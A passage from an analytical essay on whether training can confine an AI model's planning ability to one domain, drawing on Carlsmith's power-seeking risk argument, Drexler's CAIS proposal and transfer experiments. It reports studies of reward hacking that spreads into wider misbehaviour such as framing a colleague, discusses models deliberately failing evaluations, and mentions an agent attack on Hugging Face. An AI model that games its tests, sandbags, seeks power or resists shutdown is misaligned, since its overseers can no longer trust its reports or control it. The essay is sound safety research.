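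The gap between those two scores comes from the software around the model. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found a similar effect in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it was shown the game as a grid of symbols, 3.7% as images and 0.3% as the game's original text descriptions. Someone who tested only the text version might have concluded that the model could not plan in the game. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in a single attempt with the symbol grid, extra memory and maximum effort.

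Like other tests of finished models, these can't isolate transfer from math and code. OpenAI has not disclosed the mix of tasks it used to train GPT-6 Astra, which may have included games, computer use and many other environments. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can act effectively in unfamiliar settings, but it doesn't show which training produced that ability.

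## Judging whether planning can stay within one domain

Uneven transfer might seem to offer some reassurance about dangerous AI. If training on software makes a model a good planner in software and a poor one elsewhere, developers could perhaps build very capable systems that cannot plan anything outside their job. Confinement, as used here, is the claim that a system plans competently only in its training domain.

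### Why confinement would matter

Confinement would weaken a well-known argument about risk from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion;
- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
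- strategic awareness, meaning that this model of the world represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with all three properties and faulty objectives might try to gain power that nobody meant it to have. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from such power-seeking by 2070 at about 5%, though he called the estimate highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

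A system can be an agentic planner in a single domain. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plans its moves but models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. As a rough test of strategic awareness, he asks whether a system could describe, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use that knowledge in its plans. A model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as an agentic planner unless it is choosing its own actions to reach a goal.

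Carlsmith describes specialization as one way to limit what a system can do. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, could be about as useful for curing cancer as a system with all of those skills, and much less dangerous. He also imagines a system with broad skills that does strategically aware planning only on a narrow set of inputs.

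In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes building general capability out of many AI services that each perform a bounded task, a model he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service can have broad knowledge of the world and still have a bounded task. A good translation program, for example, needs to know about sports, culture and chemistry, but its task is only to translate.

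The examples from both works show that broad knowledge and planning can come apart:

| System | Does it plan towards a goal? | What it has information about |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | The Go board |
| Self-driving car, as of 2021 | Probably | Routes and nearby traffic |
| Translation program | No | Potentially almost any subject |
| Large text predictor, such as GPT-3 | Unclear | A wide range of subjects |

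A language model trained with reinforcement learning on code starts as a large text predictor and then practices long sequences of actions, so it has had far more chance than AlphaGo to acquire both broad knowledge and planning skill.

The two proposals also limit different things. Carlsmith's specialized scientist lacks the skills to do harm in other fields, while Drexler's translation program may have a great deal of knowledge that its task gives it no reason to use. Transfer experiments measure skills, so they can help show whether a model can plan outside its domain, but not whether it would.

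### From test scores to a claim about planning

Getting from transfer results to confinement takes several inferences:

1. Reinforcement learning in one domain improves a model's performance there.
2. Its performance in other domains stays the same or falls.
3. Its planning is therefore confined to the training domain.
4. The system therefore lacks the broad planning that would make it dangerous.

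A higher score in the training domain does not always mean that a model plans better. The score can rise because the answers are more readable, as probably happened in part on ACPBench's questions about plans. The model may also have learned shortcuts that work only on its training tasks. Planning skill cannot be confined to one domain unless the model has it there, so an evaluator has to establish that first.

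To show that planning stays within one domain, the scores that stay the same or fall must also measure planning. Much of the evidence of harm from math training concerns factual recall, writing style, calibration or instruction following. A software agent that can no longer recall a scientist's birthplace can look it up and continue its plan. An overconfident agent may make worse decisions, and one that ignores instructions may be less useful, but neither fault shows that the agent can't plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

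Even on a good test of planning, a model that doesn't improve in a domain may still be able to plan there. Suppose a model completes 30% of long tasks in both software and office work. After training on software, it completes 70% of the software tasks and still 30% of the office tasks. The gap between the two domains is now 40 points, but the model is as good at office work as it was before.

Pretraining gives language models some general ability, and narrow training often leaves much of it in place. One of Liu and colleagues' models still completed about a third of its online shopping tasks after training on box-pushing puzzles, so its planning was not confined to the puzzles.

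A larger drop would be better evidence if it lasted, but several of the losses covered earlier were easy to reverse or avoid. A small format reward recovered most of the instruction following that one model had lost, and mixing domains during training prevented most of the losses in reasoning. If a few hundred examples can restore a skill, a developer could restore it by accident while fixing something else, and anyone with access to the parameters could restore it deliberately.

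Whether a system that plans only within one domain is harmless depends on the domain. A system that could only prove theorems would have few ways to affect the world, but a model that can write and run programs on a connected computer can send messages, rent servers, move money and operate other AI models. Carlsmith points out that a system skilled only at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread very widely, and that one skilled only in science could design a new virus. This is partly why he defines advanced capability by particular powerful tasks and not by general intelligence.

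Narrow systems can also combine into a broad one. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One generates plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems. Together they plan to raise the company's earnings, although none of them has that goal individually.

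Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a component coordinating specialized systems on unfamiliar tasks would probably need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans over long periods. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the coordinator can itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such an arrangement could compete with a single agent. Either way, testing each component separately wouldn't settle whether the whole system can plan broadly.

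### The case for confinement

AlphaGo is the clearest example of planning confined to one domain. It plays Go extremely well but can't plan a trip or a purchase. More training would improve its play without teaching it anything about the world beyond the board. This shows that skill at planning in one domain does not automatically extend to others.

The AlphaGo example is less helpful for language models, because their training doesn't start with a single game. Carlsmith notes that training on large amounts of internet text is poorly suited to limiting what a system understands about its own situation. Reinforcement learning on code comes after that training, so a coding model would have to lose abilities AlphaGo never had in order to resemble it.

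The transfer experiments more directly support the idea that planning can stay within one domain. In Cheng and colleagues' study, logic scores rose substantially only after training on logic problems. When Liu and colleagues trained one of their models in any single environment, it succeeded less often in all the others. If planning were one general skill that grew with any kind of practice, these models should have improved elsewhere. The results count against the assumption that a model trained to plan well in one domain will plan well everywhere, though they don't establish that its planning is confined to that domain.

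Another reason not to assume that planning will be broad is that people often predict an AI system will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and Carlsmith's impression is that such predictions have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little general understanding of what was happening around them, though one might have expected driving to require it. He was also unsure whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, does anything close to weighing the long-term consequences of its moves. A very capable software agent might likewise need less general planning than its performance suggests.

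Developers could also pursue confinement deliberately. Drexler lists several ways to constrain a system without understanding its internal workings:

- limiting the information it receives during training;
- training it on a curriculum focused on one task;
- distilling it into a smaller model that holds less information;
- restarting it from a saved state, so that it retains nothing from earlier tasks.

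None of the experiments above was designed to produce a model that plans in only one domain. In most of them, researchers trained an existing general language model on a convenient set of problems. The fact that general ability survived this training is therefore weak evidence about what a developer could achieve by choosing narrow data from the start.

Drexler also argues that optimization itself favors keeping planning within a bounded task. Planning beyond the task wastes resources, so pressure to perform the task efficiently can suppress irrelevant planning as well as irrelevant actions. Ordinary RLVR applies little of this pressure, though a length penalty would add some.

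But efficiency pressure applies to the tasks in the training set. It can train a model not to reason about renting servers while translating a sentence. The penalty doesn't make the model less able to rent servers if someone later asks it to. The argument therefore gives better support for a limit on what a system does during its task than for a limit on what it can do. Drexler acknowledges that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe general agents.

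### Commercial pull towards breadth

Even if planning can be confined to one domain, developers may not want to sell systems limited in this way. A general system copes better when the task changes, and a customer who uses one doesn't have to coordinate separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel. But Carlsmith observes that specialists can be better at their own tasks, just as a dedicated camera takes better pictures than a phone.

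The cost of training favors a shared general model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply to Drexler's report, illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose training a separate system for each task costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. The total costs would be:

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, then adapted |
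|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The size of the saving depends entirely on the assumed split between shared and separate costs, but the example helps explain why developers start almost every specialized language model from a general one.

Running costs, however, favor narrower models. A general model uses more computation per request than a narrow task may need, so *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that developers will compress models after adapting them. A compressed translation model might actually lose the ability to plan in other domains. The reply offers no measurements of this, and it predicts that jobs such as running a company will continue to benefit from very general ability.

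Ngo gives two further reasons to expect broad systems. First, people use many of the same mental abilities for different jobs, so building those abilities into one system may be more efficient than duplicating them. Second, some tasks are hard to divide. To write his response to Drexler, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of the proposal in mind and revise that impression as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to split that work between separate services.

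He does agree with part of the forecast. He thinks AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does nearly everything better than humans. Systems with limited planning could therefore matter for some time, even if general agents eventually overtake them.

Four years after his report, Drexler reviewed it in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but found that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still saw no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of task-focused ones. But he thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that developers would probably build them.

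These are all arguments about incentives, and the most recent is about three years old. Developers' choices since then generally fit the prediction of breadth. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on a broader mixture than R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues treat narrowness as a fault to correct, and advise developers who don't know where customers will use an agent to choose training environments that help it generalize. If developers are working to remove confinement, it is unlikely to last where it arises only as a side effect.

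### Skills and dispositions

A disposition is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Training in one domain can change a model's dispositions in others even if its skills there stay the same. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on reward hacking.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with exploitable checks. Models that discovered the exploits then misbehaved in unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

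Anthropic has not published the details of its training or the parameters of its models, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. They used programming-contest problems and left three ways to cheat the tests.

The models learned about the exploits in one of two ways. In the first, the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most of the training settings. In the second, the team fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

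The team measured wider misbehavior with six tests adapted from the Anthropic study. These are the results for the Olmo models that learned about the exploits from documents:

| Model | Average misbehavior, six tests | Framed a colleague | Average on the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
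| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much the averages depend on the test about framing a colleague. In the first 7B run, that test accounts for about 84% of the total. A tendency to blame others in one scenario is serious, but it is a narrower problem than one would infer from the average.

Golechha and colleagues compared these models with controls trained with the same reinforcement learning but with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The evidence from the smaller model's first run was less clear, because its control had also drifted towards misbehavior. Without that control, some of the smaller model's drift would have looked like an effect of cheating.

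The documents may also have caused some of the misbehavior, since fine-tuning on them raised the misbehavior scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this in its own models. When the team accidentally used both the documents and the prompt, misbehavior rose in three of the models but fell significantly in GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers also picked most of the checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked. They conclude that reward hacking was consistent in their experiments but wider misalignment was not.

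These results make it unsafe to assume that narrow training has only narrow effects on behavior. They are much weaker evidence about planning, because the six tests measure how often a model behaves badly in particular situations, not whether it can carry out a long plan in an unfamiliar domain. A model could become more willing to deceive people in every domain and still plan poorly outside software.

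Cheating on a test also does not show that a model has made reward its goal. Drexler emphasizes that rewards in reinforcement learning guide changes to a system and are not necessarily something the trained system seeks. The cheating could instead be a habit that training strengthened. Such a habit can still do harm, but how far it spreads is a separate question from whether the model can plan for long-term goals.

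The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved broadly trained models, so it can't show what a narrowly trained model would be able or inclined to do.

### A test that could support confinement

Researchers could test directly whether planning stays within one domain by training one copy of a model only on software, another only on office work and a third only on simulated laboratory experiments, with the same amount of computation for each. They would leave a fourth copy untrained for comparison and repeat each training run with several random seeds. Using several domains would show whether planning stays within the training domain in general or only when that domain is software.

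Every copy would then attempt long tasks in all three domains and in at least one domain that no copy had trained on. The tasks need to be long because short ones can hide large differences in planning. A model that gets 99% of steps right and can't recover from mistakes would complete 97% of three-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. At 95% of steps right, it would complete 86% and 8%. The researchers should also count badly formatted actions separately from poor choices.

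A low score outside the training domain would mean little unless the researchers had tried hard to raise it with different prompts, better tools, worked examples and repeated attempts. They should then fine-tune each trained copy, and the untrained copy, on a few examples, say 200, from the domain where the trained copy did badly. If the software model improves as quickly as the untrained one, software training has probably not removed much ability in that domain. If it needs many more examples, the loss is greater.

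Strategic awareness needs its own test. Researchers could ask Carlsmith's questions about computing power and being turned off, but good answers would show only that the model has the relevant knowledge. To see whether its plans use that knowledge, they could give it tasks in a closed environment where it may request more computing time. The extra time would help in half of the tasks and make no difference in the rest. A model that asks for it mainly when it helps is taking the value of resources into account.

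The researchers should publish in advance what would count against confinement. For example, they might commit to these thresholds for the software model:

| Result | Success on long software tasks | Success on long tasks in every other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Supports confinement | At least 60% | At most 10% with the best prompts and tools, and at most 20% after 200 examples |
| Counts against confinement | At least 60% | More than 30% in any one domain, with or without the examples |
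| Inconclusive | Any other combination | Any other combination |

The exact numbers are illustrative. With 400 tasks per domain, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the gaps between the thresholds are much larger than sampling error. Differences between training runs would add some uncertainty.

A second experiment could test the effect of deliberately narrow training data. Researchers would train one model from scratch on code and technical documents and another on general text, then bring both to the same level of skill in software. If the narrow model's planning stayed confined to software after elicitation, developers would have a practical way to limit planning. If that model needed far more training to reach the same level, confinement would be possible but expensive, and commercial pressure would probably discourage it.

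A strategically aware model might also do badly on a test on purpose. Carlsmith warns that such a model could have reasons to manipulate its own evaluation, and cites a precedent that involved no planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop reproducing there.

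Reading a model's chain of thought won't reliably reveal whether it is failing a planning test deliberately. Golechha and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned about solving a problem honestly and then cheated, more often with a higher KL penalty. Fine-tuning on successful examples is a stronger check than prompting because it directly trains the model to succeed, though it can't rule out deliberate failure completely. A finding that planning stays within one domain would also apply only to the version tested, so developers would have to repeat the test after adding new tools or training data.
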